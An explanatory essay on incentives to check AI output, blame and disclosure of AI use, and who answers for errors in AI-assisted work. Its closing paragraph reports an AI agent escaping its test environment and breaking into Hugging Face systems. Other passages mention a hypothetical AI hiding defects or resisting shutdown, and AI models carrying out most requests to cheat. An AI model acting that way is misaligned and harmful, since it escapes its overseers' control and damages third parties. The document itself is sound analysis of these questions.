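The evidence is strongest for m, the reduction in the sanction when an analyst blames the AI. In most of the blame experiments, observers did not judge people who had used AI more leniently, which suggests that m is close to zero or slightly negative, although those experiments measured opinions and not sanctions. But analysts decide whether to check before anyone judges them, so their decision depends on the m they expect. An analyst who wrongly expects the excuse to halve the sanction will skip the check and then receive the full sanction.

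A catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. In the organisation-chart experiment, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's drafts caught 41% of the planted errors. At that rate, an hour-long check would save the analyst only 0.82 hours, less time than it took, even if the analyst had no excuse. A rate of 80% is more plausible for fabricated references, which are easier to catch than errors in a budget.

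Pressure at work may make employees less careful with AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey covering 47 countries, employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI (a correlation of 0.31). Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. Both figures include people who said this happened only rarely; 42% said they relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes.

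The model predicts that staff will leave output unchecked, but seeing them do so doesn't confirm it, because people who simply trust the tool wouldn't check either. There is also little public evidence on d or S. A direct test would be to tell a random half of staff that AI errors will count for less in their performance reviews, then compare how many sources each half opens. The closest experiments, by Le and Kunz, found a modest link between feeling accountable and catching errors.

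### Better tools can mean worse reports

If a better tool halves the error rate to 5%, an hour-long check saves the analyst only 0.8 hours on average, so it is no longer worth the analyst's time. The organisation would still gain from the check.

With the old tool and a check, 2% of drafts go out with a serious error. The organisation loses an average of 2 hours per draft to these errors and spends another hour checking. With the better tool and no check, 5% go out with a serious error, and the organisation loses an average of 5 hours per draft. The improvement has therefore made the organisation worse off. The unchecked error rate would have to be below 3% for the organisation to do better than it did with the old tool.

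Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, describe a human-AI contracting paradox, in which the rarer an AI's errors are, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep looking for them. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If an employer can't see how hard people check and pays them only according to whether the finished work is right, the payment needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This is true of bonuses for each correct answer, random spot checks and more complicated schemes.

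With no excuse available, the analyst will check only if the sanction S exceeds c ÷ (p × q × d). This threshold is 25 hours when the error rate is 10%, 50 hours when it is 5% and 250 hours when it is 1%. Few employers would want to impose a sanction of 250 hours, which is more than six weeks' work, for one missed error.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors and paying a bonus to people who catch them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. For example, if 5% of drafts contained a planted error and the analyst caught 80% of those, a bonus worth more than 25 hours of the analyst's time would make an hour's check worthwhile however good the tool was. The employer would pay out the equivalent of about one hour of the analyst's time per draft on average.

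The main application of planted errors is data labelling, where an employer can insert a wrong label and remove it afterwards. Planting a false reference in a client's report is riskier, because someone has to make sure it is removed. The scheme also works poorly if staff can tell planted errors from real ones.

### When two people are supposed to check

Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through, because each reviewer may check less carefully when relying on the other. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors, but two who rely on each other catch only 50% each. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, which is less than the single reviewer catches and uses two people's time.

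It is optimistic to assume that reviewers miss errors independently, because they are likely to overlook the same ones, such as an invented article credited to a famous researcher. If the second reviewer catches only errors that the first also catches, the pair finds no more than the first reviewer's 50%.

The checking model shows why people might check less when they expect someone else to check too. If the analyst believes the manager will catch half of the remaining errors, the analyst's own check prevents only half as many delivered errors. It then saves 0.8 hours instead of 1.6, which is less than the hour it takes. Expecting a reviewer to catch half the errors has the same effect as an excuse that halves the sanction. The manager may reason the same way about the analyst. If each could catch 80% of errors, either would stop checking once they thought the other was more than about 47%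 likely to have checked.

Two careful reviewers would still be worth having. If each independently caught 80% of errors, they would catch 96% together, and the second check would save the organisation another 1.6 hours for an hour's work. The difficulty is getting the second person to do the check. Le and Kunz's experiment on teamwork fits this explanation, but its participants could not see a colleague's checks or rely on a particular catch rate.

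If nobody checks a document before it is sent, the recipient may have to. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which 38% of desk workers reported receiving "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. An analyst who saves an hour by not checking can easily create more than an hour of work for a colleague.

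### Whether to admit using AI

Disclosing AI use would help the next reviewer decide which drafts to check. Suppose 2% of drafts written without AI contain a serious error, compared with 10% of unchecked AI drafts. A manager who faces the same costs and sanctions as the analyst would save an average of 0.32 hours by checking a draft they believe was written without AI, and 1.6 hours by checking one they know came from an AI. Checking takes an hour, so this manager will check only if the analyst says that the draft came from an AI.

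The analyst also has to decide whether to disclose using AI. Suppose that admitting it always loses the analyst 2 hours' worth of standing with the manager. Hiding it loses the analyst 30 hours' worth if anyone finds out, on top of any sanction for an error, and nothing otherwise. Hiding it is then better for the analyst if the chance of discovery is below 2/30, or about 7%.

If people can discover an analyst's use of AI only by tracing an error, the chance of discovery is 1% for an analyst who checks the draft and 5% for one who doesn't. Both do better by not disclosing their AI use, and the one who checks has even less reason to disclose. But if computer records or colleagues' talk add a further 10% chance of discovery, both do better by disclosing it.

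#### The price of admitting it

Experiments confirm that people often think less of employees who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to judge them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one experiment in which 1,215 people read about employees who had help from an AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both of the other groups.

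The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. In another experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and earned more if the candidate they picked did well. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI. The raters were judging strangers, and they might judge a colleague with a good reputation less harshly.

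Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, which Ober (2025) summarises in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. It also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell further if someone else exposed the AI use. These results broadly support the disclosure model, in which admitting AI use carries a smaller penalty than being found out. They don't show how likely discovery is, which the choice to disclose depends on.

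#### Where everyone uses it

Two studies of software engineers suggest that the penalty for using AI shrinks as AI becomes normal. In *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers identical code. The engineers rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) attributes that entire penalty to reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, and reports that only 41% of the engineers at that company had adopted it.

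Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly assigned labels showing the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. This is some evidence that m is close to zero among people who use AI every day.

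However, the label appeared in a short note accompanying the code, and the researchers didn't ask every participant whether they had noticed it. Reviewers who missed the label couldn't have penalised the code for it, so the study may understate any penalty. The same reviewers did rate identical code lower when its author had a junior title, so labels could affect their ratings. The study also wasn't preregistered.

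Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports similar variation between workplaces. The software company asked 961 American office workers to rate a colleague based on one email. Those who learned that AI had helped with it were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. In workplaces that celebrate AI use, the tendency to see AI users as lazier was almost absent. But Atlassian didn't assign people to workplaces at random, so the difference may arise because these workplaces employ more people who like AI, not because of their culture.

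#### What workers do

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of employees who use AI said they had hidden it at some point, either by presenting AI-generated content as their own or by avoiding saying that they had used it. In a 2026 Atlassian survey, nearly 80% of American office workers said they were open about their use. Both can be true, since someone who is usually open may still have hidden it once. But if disclosure harms workers as much as Atlassian's experiment suggests, they are more open than the simple model would predict. This may be because some workers value honesty for its own sake and others have employers who set targets for AI use.

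*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, found that 39% would disclose AI use only if the client asked. About 26% of clients expected workers to raise it first, but only about 9% of workers said they would. A client who doesn't ask may therefore wrongly take a worker's silence to mean that they didn't use AI.

Employers could remove the choice of whether to disclose AI use by making it visible, but workers may then use AI less, even when it helps. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who received a better-paid second job. All the workers knew the evaluator would see their accuracy, and some knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

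Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when their switches were private and 26.2% when the evaluator could see them, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to judge them only on how accurate they would be with the same AI. When some of the workers later rated one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, so workers had reason to fear that switching would count against them.

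This is stronger evidence than the vignette studies because the workers were doing a paid job and wanted another. Most of them would have been more accurate if they had relied on the AI more. In work where people rely on AI too much, the same reluctance could improve accuracy.

### How harsh sanctions can reduce reporting

Suppose the analyst discovers a false reference after the report has gone out, and nobody else knows. If the analyst keeps quiet, there is a 50% chance that somebody will trace the error. If the firm imposes the same 40-hour sanction whether the error is reported or traced, the analyst loses 40 hours by reporting it and 20 on average by keeping quiet. An analyst who would give up 30 hours for a clear conscience will still report the error.

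If the firm doubles the sanction to 80 hours, the analyst loses 80 hours by reporting and 40 by staying silent. The gap is now 40 hours, so the same analyst keeps quiet. The harsher sanction also doubles what the analyst saves by checking before release, from 1.6 to 3.2 hours, so the firm may get fewer errors but hear about a smaller share of them. That is a bad trade if an error costs much less to correct in the first week than after a client has relied on it.

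The firm can avoid much of this problem by being more lenient with people who report their own errors. If it keeps the 80-hour sanction for errors that others uncover but imposes only 20 hours on people who come forward, the analyst is better off reporting an error than staying silent. Courts are often similarly lenient with lawyers who quickly correct a false citation.

This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in the case of AI errors. The closest finding in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey concerns strict rules. Among employees who use AI, 67% of those whose employer had banned generative AI had taken risks such as uploading sensitive information to public tools, compared with 56% of those whose employer had a policy guiding its use and 33% of those with no policy.

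The figure doesn't show that bans cause risky behaviour. It leaves out employees who obey a ban, since they don't use AI, so it mostly covers people who were already willing to break rules. Employers with more sensitive information may also be more likely to ban AI. The survey didn't measure harsh sanctions, which are different from bans.

### Delegating to avoid blame

People can also consider blame when choosing whom to rely on. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) studied this in *Managerial advice-taking* by asking 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. Each manager received the same deliberately poor recommendation, from either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it.

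In an experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, managers normally had to write a justification if their final forecast was off by more than 10%. In half of the conditions, they were exempt if they had left their adviser's recommendation unchanged. The researchers call these advisers "blamable" because managers could blame them for a bad forecast.

| Adviser | Average adjustment, not blamable | Average adjustment, blamable | Forecast error, not blamable | Forecast error, blamable |
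|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.1% | 2.8% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| AI | 5.2% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

Managers adjusted a human expert's poor advice less when they could blame the expert for it, and their forecasts were somewhat worse. They didn't do this with the AI, although they had the same exemption from blame. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. This fits the evidence that blaming an AI achieves little. Managers who found the AI easier to interact with seemed more willing to use it as a scapegoat.

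The results are suggestive at best. The difference between the human and the AI narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059), and only 23 managers had a blamable human adviser. Nobody chose between a human and an AI, so the experiment shows a difference in how managers used the advice they were given, not a direct preference. The threat was only a 200-character explanation, which is far milder than a ruined reputation. Managers felt less responsible with a blamable AI too, but this didn't lead them to accept its advice, which fits poorly with the researchers' explanation.

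#### Not reading the work

In the checking model, an analyst may also be able to reduce blame by never looking at the output. Suppose the sanction is 40 hours for an analyst who read the output, but people halve it to 20 for one who handed over the whole task and never saw the result.

An analyst who reads and checks the draft spends an hour on it and faces an average sanction of 0.4 hours, for a total of 1.4. Sending it out unread reduces the average total to 1 hour, so the analyst is better off not reading it, but the organisation then loses an average of 10 hours per draft instead of 3. This result depends on observers being lenient towards people who delegate blindly, and the only evidence for that is the small effect in the experiment with logic puzzles. People in an office may well consider not reading a report worse than misreading it.

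Workers can delegate too much even without an excuse. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. In its illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12.

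A worker who can't spot the AI's errors gets an average of 4.5 units, minus the effort, from doing the task by hand and 3.1 from handing it to the AI, so the worker will delegate whenever the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort. At every level of effort in the example, the institution does better if the worker does the task by hand, because it loses more than the worker does from a failure and less from the worker's effort.

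Huang and colleagues also show that behaviour can change abruptly. The gain or loss from delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is usually to delegate everything or nothing. If two workers have almost the same skill at spotting errors, one may therefore do all the work by hand while the other delegates it all. This is a mathematical result about rational workers, and real people have habits and may change more gradually.

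#### Asking for results without asking how

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied deliberate cheating. This differs from carelessness, but both can involve avoiding details that it is convenient not to know. Participants saw a series of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report for them.

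| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They gave the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a goal between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People were least honest when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly how. The last figure may exaggerate the difference, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

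When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked people and machines to cheat about equally often in the die-roll task, and machines only slightly more often in a similar task about taxes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that machines make people more dishonest than human assistants would. The human and AI assistants differed more in how often they complied. Human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, and the AI models about 60% to 95%. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

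Nobody in these experiments had a boss who might punish them, so the results probably reflect people's wish to think well of themselves more than a wish to avoid sanctions. A similar temptation could still arise in an office. A manager who tells an AI agent to "find strong support for text-message reminders" hasn't asked it to invent a study, and can say so if it does. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. If the firm keeps the manager's instruction, anyone investigating the false study can read its exact wording.

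## Arguments about who should answer for machine-produced work

People disagree about who should answer for faulty AI-assisted work: the person who signs it, the managers who set the conditions, the organisation, or the company that supplied the tool. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different questions. In the case of the consultancy with the invented references, the firm should compensate the client, the analyst, manager and partner should each answer for what they failed to do, and the supplier should answer for very little. The answer changes most when an AI agent produces more than anyone can read, because responsibility then lies mainly with whoever chose to run it at that scale.

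### Why the AI tool can't answer for the work

Accountability works partly by making people think ahead. DeBardeleben argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that human operators know a bad decision may limit what their employer lets them do later. An AI system has no career, professional standing or pay to lose, and no money to pay a refund. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off after a mistake, but DeBardeleben calls this feedback, not accountability, because the system had nothing at stake when it acted. Even a model that could predict that a false reference would embarrass the firm would have nothing at stake.

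The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that an AI system can't be liable in English law because it isn't a legal person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that because an AI agent "can owe nothing", the duties must fall on someone else.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can also point to the fault of other people or organisations, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. If a client sued the consultancy in California, the firm could argue that its supplier was at fault, but not that the tool caused the harm autonomously.

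DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might have something to lose but doubts that this would be safe, because a system that valued its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down. It is also unclear whom a sanction would apply to. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether every version of a machine would have to answer for what one version did.

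Whether a machine could deserve blame is a separate, philosophical question. Killoran and Park (2026) say in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that it can't, because moral responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the capacity to repair harm. Even if they are wrong, a machine that deserved blame couldn't compensate the health authority. A machine could also gain legal standing without deserving blame, since companies are already legal persons although people don't think they have feelings.

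Killoran and Park still think that when people blame an AI, managers can learn something about what went wrong, whoever turns out to be at fault. "I don't know how it works" suggests poor training or a tool that explains too little. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the organisation has given the tool too much authority. Complaints that the AI did something unethical suggest that it broke a shared norm. A manager who hears that the AI made up the references could therefore ask whether the analyst knew this might happen and was free to replace them.

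### The person who submits or signs the work

The simplest position is that whoever puts their name to a piece of work answers for all of it. The client then has one person to ask, and that person has a strong reason to check the work before it goes out. Without this rule, everyone can blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues imagine a bank whose lending team has discriminated against applicants. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, the supplier says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't find a single decisive action.

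The position also follows the ordinary rule for machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias explains that people who operate a machine according to its instructions accept responsibility for what it does. Someone who lights a candle and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. An AI supplier's warning to check the output resembles an operating instruction, so the analyst who ignored it is more like the person who burned down the house.

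The best objection to holding the signer accountable is that the signer may have little control over the work. The consultancy's partner couldn't tell which sentences the tool had written. If senior staff can make a junior employee sign, the rule also makes it easy to create a moral crumple zone, in which someone takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. It is also unclear whom the rule applies to, since the analyst submitted the list and the partner signed the report.

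Defenders of the rule can reply that signing is a choice. A partner who knows too little can ask where the references came from, or refuse to sign, and the rule gives them a reason to do so, much as it does for lawyers. This reply is good in the partner's case but weaker for an analyst who would lose their job by missing the deadline, and so has little real choice about submitting the work.

### The people who set deadlines, tools and staffing

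A second view is that managers should answer for errors in proportion to their control over the conditions that produced them. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) provide a theory that supports this view in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that control enables people to get good results from AI and accountability motivates them to do so. They define control as understanding what is happening and being able to influence it predictably.

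Problems arise when the person accountable for errors wants to prevent them but lacks the control to do so, or when the person in control isn't accountable and so has less reason to prevent them. A person in control can cause both problems at once by passing the accountability to someone without control. If only the analyst suffers for the invented references, the manager has little reason to allow more time for the next report.

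Suppose the analyst had four hours that afternoon and spent one drafting. Looking up all forty titles would take two more hours, while comparing every article with the summary would take four. The analyst had time to discover that three articles didn't exist, but not to find every real article to which the tool had attributed the wrong finding. On this view, the analyst should answer for the invented articles and the manager for most of the misdescribed findings, provided the analyst said that nobody had checked them. If the manager had allowed only two hours in total, the manager would have to answer for most of both kinds of error.

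Grote and colleagues also argue that accountability should depend on the technology. If a system is simple enough for its users to understand and leaves the final decision to them, the users should answer for the results. If it is more complex but doesn't change during use, they think its developers should answer, because users have at best partial control. Developers should also be the first to answer for systems that keep learning from new data, but if they can't control such a system, their senior management should answer for how it functions.

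Taken literally, the theory would make the supplier responsible for the consultancy's references, since most office chatbots are complex models that stay fixed between updates. That seems wrong, because the analyst didn't need to understand the model to check whether an article existed. It fits the German bank's loan consultants better, because they had to defend refusals that they could neither explain nor change.

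Critics can object that shares of control are hard to measure. A manager and an analyst will disagree, for example, about whether one afternoon was enough time to check the work. Dividing responsibility among many people may also leave each with too little to care about. But a firm can usually look up the budget, and it doesn't need exact percentages to see that allowing no hours for checking made errors likely.

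A harder question is who decides each party's share of accountability. Grote and colleagues want developers, users and their managers to negotiate the shares, and hope that a shared norm of accountability will lead powerful parties to accept theirs. They acknowledge that powerful parties often get better results at others' expense. A junior analyst has very little to bargain with, so negotiation alone may well reproduce this imbalance. The paper offers six propositions for other researchers to test and presents no data.

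### The organisation that delivers the work

The health authority hired the consultancy rather than an individual analyst. It can't see who set the deadline or who skimmed the draft, and it shouldn't have to find out before it gets its money back. The consultancy received the fee, can insure itself against errors and can spread the cost over many projects. The consultancy should therefore answer to the health authority whoever was at fault, and deal with individual responsibility internally.

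English law supports the same conclusion. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a non-binding legal statement in 2026 on harm that AI causes unintentionally. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that businesses can't escape legal responsibility simply because a chatbot produced false information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also predicts that a court would treat an AI agent as an instrument of the organisation that deploys it.

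The statement covers two legal routes to an organisation's liability, according to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for a wrong that an employee commits at work. An organisation can also have a non-delegable duty, which it keeps even when it gives the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version says more about these duties than the draft did. The difference between the two routes could matter as AI agents do more. The health authority can point to the analyst's carelessness as an employee's wrong, but there may be no such wrong if an agent makes an error overnight and everyone has followed a sensible procedure.

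However, a refund doesn't necessarily make anyone check the next report. DeBardeleben argues that liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact" unless an organisation turns it into controls before an AI acts. A large firm might treat occasional refunds as a cost of doing business. It might also pay the client and then dismiss the analyst, with nobody outside the firm to ask whether that was fair.

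Separating the client's refund from the question of who was at fault partly solves the problem. The client gets its money without waiting for an inquiry, so the inquiry can take the time it needs to be fair. But the firm is still judging its own case. If the partner who signed the report also runs the inquiry, that partner has an interest in blaming the analyst.

### The company that supplied the tool

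Suppliers can see how their tools fail across thousands of customers, while users can see only the output. A single improvement by the supplier can also prevent errors for all of those customers. Making a user answer for a defect that a reasonable user couldn't detect is unfair and gives the supplier less reason to fix it.

Some law supports this. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats an AI system as a product and the company that provides it as the manufacturer. But the directive mainly helps individuals who suffer injury or damage to property, so a consultancy wanting to recover a refund would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

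The main objection to holding suppliers responsible is that they can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose tool. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that placing the whole burden on any one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The UK taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee.

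Holding the supplier responsible only for hidden defects answers much of this objection. The invented references were foreseeable, since suppliers know that their models produce them, but they weren't hidden, because anyone could have looked up the titles. But if the tool had labelled each reference "source verified" without opening any of the sources, the analyst would have had good reason to trust the list, and the supplier should answer for the label.

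Blaming the supplier may also be a more effective excuse than blaming the tool. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which adding a developer to a story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their judgements of the AI largely unchanged. People seem to divide responsibility among the humans they know about. If this holds in offices, an analyst avoids more blame by mentioning the manager's deadline than by mentioning the AI.

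### The responsibility gap

All four positions assume that somebody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias argued in 2004 that for some machines nobody can. In his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. Operators used to meet this condition because they could learn from the manual how a machine would behave. But a machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

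One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

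Matthias argues that having a person check the machine's output is not a solution for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He reasons that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine.

That answer doesn't work for the consultancy. In the earlier example, a summary that takes eight hours by hand took five with the tool, including a full check of the sources, so the tool is worth having even if someone checks everything it writes. The analyst couldn't predict which references it would invent, but could identify them before anyone relied on them. An unpredictable tool therefore doesn't create a responsibility gap if people have a real chance to inspect its output before release.

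### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that the problem AI tends to create is an abundance of responsible people, not a shortage. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even if all he can honestly say is that he did his best and couldn't have avoided it.

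Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Many people who build and use an AI system meet both conditions.

In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car speeds up when its sensors mistake a short gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner has fitted tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but the engineer and the owner must both answer for it. Kiener adds that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, so one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because someone else is also responsible.

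When many people are responsible, it may be impractical to make them all answer, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Kiener proposes that someone volunteer. A person who takes responsibility gives others permission to hold them answerable, so nobody is singled out unfairly.

The consultancy's report fits Kiener's account much better than Matthias's. The analyst, manager and partner all contributed to the false references, and all had a duty to guard against them. The dilemma is fairly mild inside the firm, because three people can explain themselves quickly. It is worse at the supplier, where hundreds of employees may have worked on the model. The partner could volunteer to answer to the client, which would be fairer than naming the analyst in public. If the partner chose the analyst to answer instead, that would just single out one person.

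The strongest reply on Matthias's behalf is that someone can be answerable without being to blame. The lorry driver owes an explanation but deserves no punishment, so a gap remains if people want someone who deserves to be punished. Kiener responds that once people answer honestly for what they did, it is unclear why anyone would need more. He accepts that blame may be appropriate if their answers reveal a fault.

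Matthias and Kiener can both be right, because they mean different things by responsibility. Matthias's version requires control, while Kiener's requires only a contribution and a duty, which makes it closer to accountability without the sanction. An employer deciding whether to issue a warning needs to know about fault, so Kiener's version isn't enough for discipline. In this case, though, applying his account reveals the fault, because none of the three could honestly say they had done their best.

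### Four tests

Four questions help to decide what each party should answer for. The first is who could have prevented the error, and the second is who knew, or should have known, that it was likely. The third is who gained from doing the work this way, since it is unfair to keep the savings from a shortcut and leave others with the losses. The fourth is who can prevent a repeat.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Ability to prevent a repeat | Should answer for |
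|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | High over the list, none over the deadline | High: knew that nobody had looked up the titles | Low: a few hours saved | Low: only in their own work | Not looking up the titles, and not saying so |
| Manager | High: set the deadline and could return the draft | Medium: could have guessed from the speed of the work | Medium: a project on time | Medium: the team's deadlines and habits | The rushed schedule and the skimmed review |
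| Partner | High over release | Low, but only for want of a question | High: a share of the profits | High across their projects | Signing without asking, and explaining it to the client |
| Firm | High over tools, training and budgets | High about such tools, low about this report | Highest: the fee and the cheaper labour | Highest across all projects | The refund, the correction and any missing time or training |
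| Supplier | High over the tool, none over the report | High about error rates, none about this report | Low: a licence fee | High for this type of error | Hidden defects and false assurances, but not this list |

The tests can disagree. The partner had much control and benefited from the project but knew very little, while the analyst knew the most but gained the least. Which tests should count for more depends on the purpose of the decision. Control and knowledge matter most for a warning or dismissal, because it is unfair to punish people for something they couldn't have prevented or foreseen. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay the client. The ability to prevent a repeat matters most when the firm decides what to change, and even people who did nothing wrong may have to help make those changes.

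This is why most of the four positions can be true together. The firm can owe the whole refund while the analyst and the manager each receive a warning, and the firm can still claim against its supplier if the tool had a hidden defect. The dispute is between those who think the person who submits the work should answer for all of it and those who would take the conditions into account. The control test supports the second group, but it doesn't excuse the analyst, who had time to look up the titles and could have admitted not doing so.

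### When the facts change

| Change | Analyst | Manager and partner | Firm | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm hadn't authorised the tool | Answers for more | Answer for less, unless they tolerated it | Still answers to the client | Answers for no more than before |
| The firm made the tool compulsory | Answers for less if there was no time to check | Answer for more if they set the workload | Answers for more | No change |
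| Someone knew of a specific defect | Answers for more if warned | Answer for more if they didn't pass on a warning | Answers for more if it was told | Answers for more if it hid the defect |
| An AI agent produces too much to read | Answers for little in any single report | Answer for more if they chose the volume | Answers for nearly everything | Answers for more if it promised that nobody needed to check |

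#### An unauthorised tool

If the analyst secretly used a chatbot that the firm had banned, the manager and partner had less reason to suspect invented references. The analyst should answer for breaking the rule as well as for the missing check. But the manager can't use the ban as a defence if everybody knew the team couldn't meet its deadlines without AI. In either case, the firm is still responsible to the health authority, which paid it for the report and received a faulty one.

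#### A compulsory tool

When a tool is compulsory, the analyst controls only the checking, so the analyst's responsibility depends on the time available for it. An analyst who has two hours to look up the titles is as responsible as before. If there is no time to check, the analyst should answer only for failing to say so, and the person who set the workload should answer for the errors.

Employers may sometimes have good reason to require AI. The UK taskforce concluded that professionals could be liable for using it negligently, or for not using it when a competent colleague in the same field would have. But staff who are required to use AI must still use it carefully, which strengthens the case for giving them time to check its output.

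#### A known defect

Suppose one version of an AI tool sometimes drops the decimal point from percentages. If the supplier knows and tells nobody, it should answer for much of the harm, because no customer could have known. If it warns the firm and the firm doesn't tell its staff, the firm should answer for more of it. Once an analyst has read the warning, using an unchecked percentage is harder to excuse.

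A warning doesn't transfer all responsibility to whoever receives it, though, because suppliers and employers could then protect themselves just by issuing one. A supplier that can fix the defect cheaply should still do so, and a firm that has warned its staff should still give them time to check.

#### More output than anyone can read

Suppose an AI agent writes 200 thirty-page reports a week and a reviewer needs an hour to read each one. In a 35-hour week, the reviewer can read 35 and has no real chance of catching errors in the other 165. This is much closer to the case that worried Matthias, who warned that people can't supervise machines that work too fast for them. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) already say it can be difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions, even though regulators want the organisation that deploys the agents to be responsible.

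If a firm has an AI agent produce 200 reports and assigns one person to review them, blaming the reviewer for an error in a report they never had time to open would be unfair. The firm could hire five more people or run the agent more slowly. If it does neither, the person who chose the volume should answer for the error, because they could have predicted that some errors would be missed, even if nobody could have predicted this particular one.

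DeBardeleben describes a real case from July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. But people had told it to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

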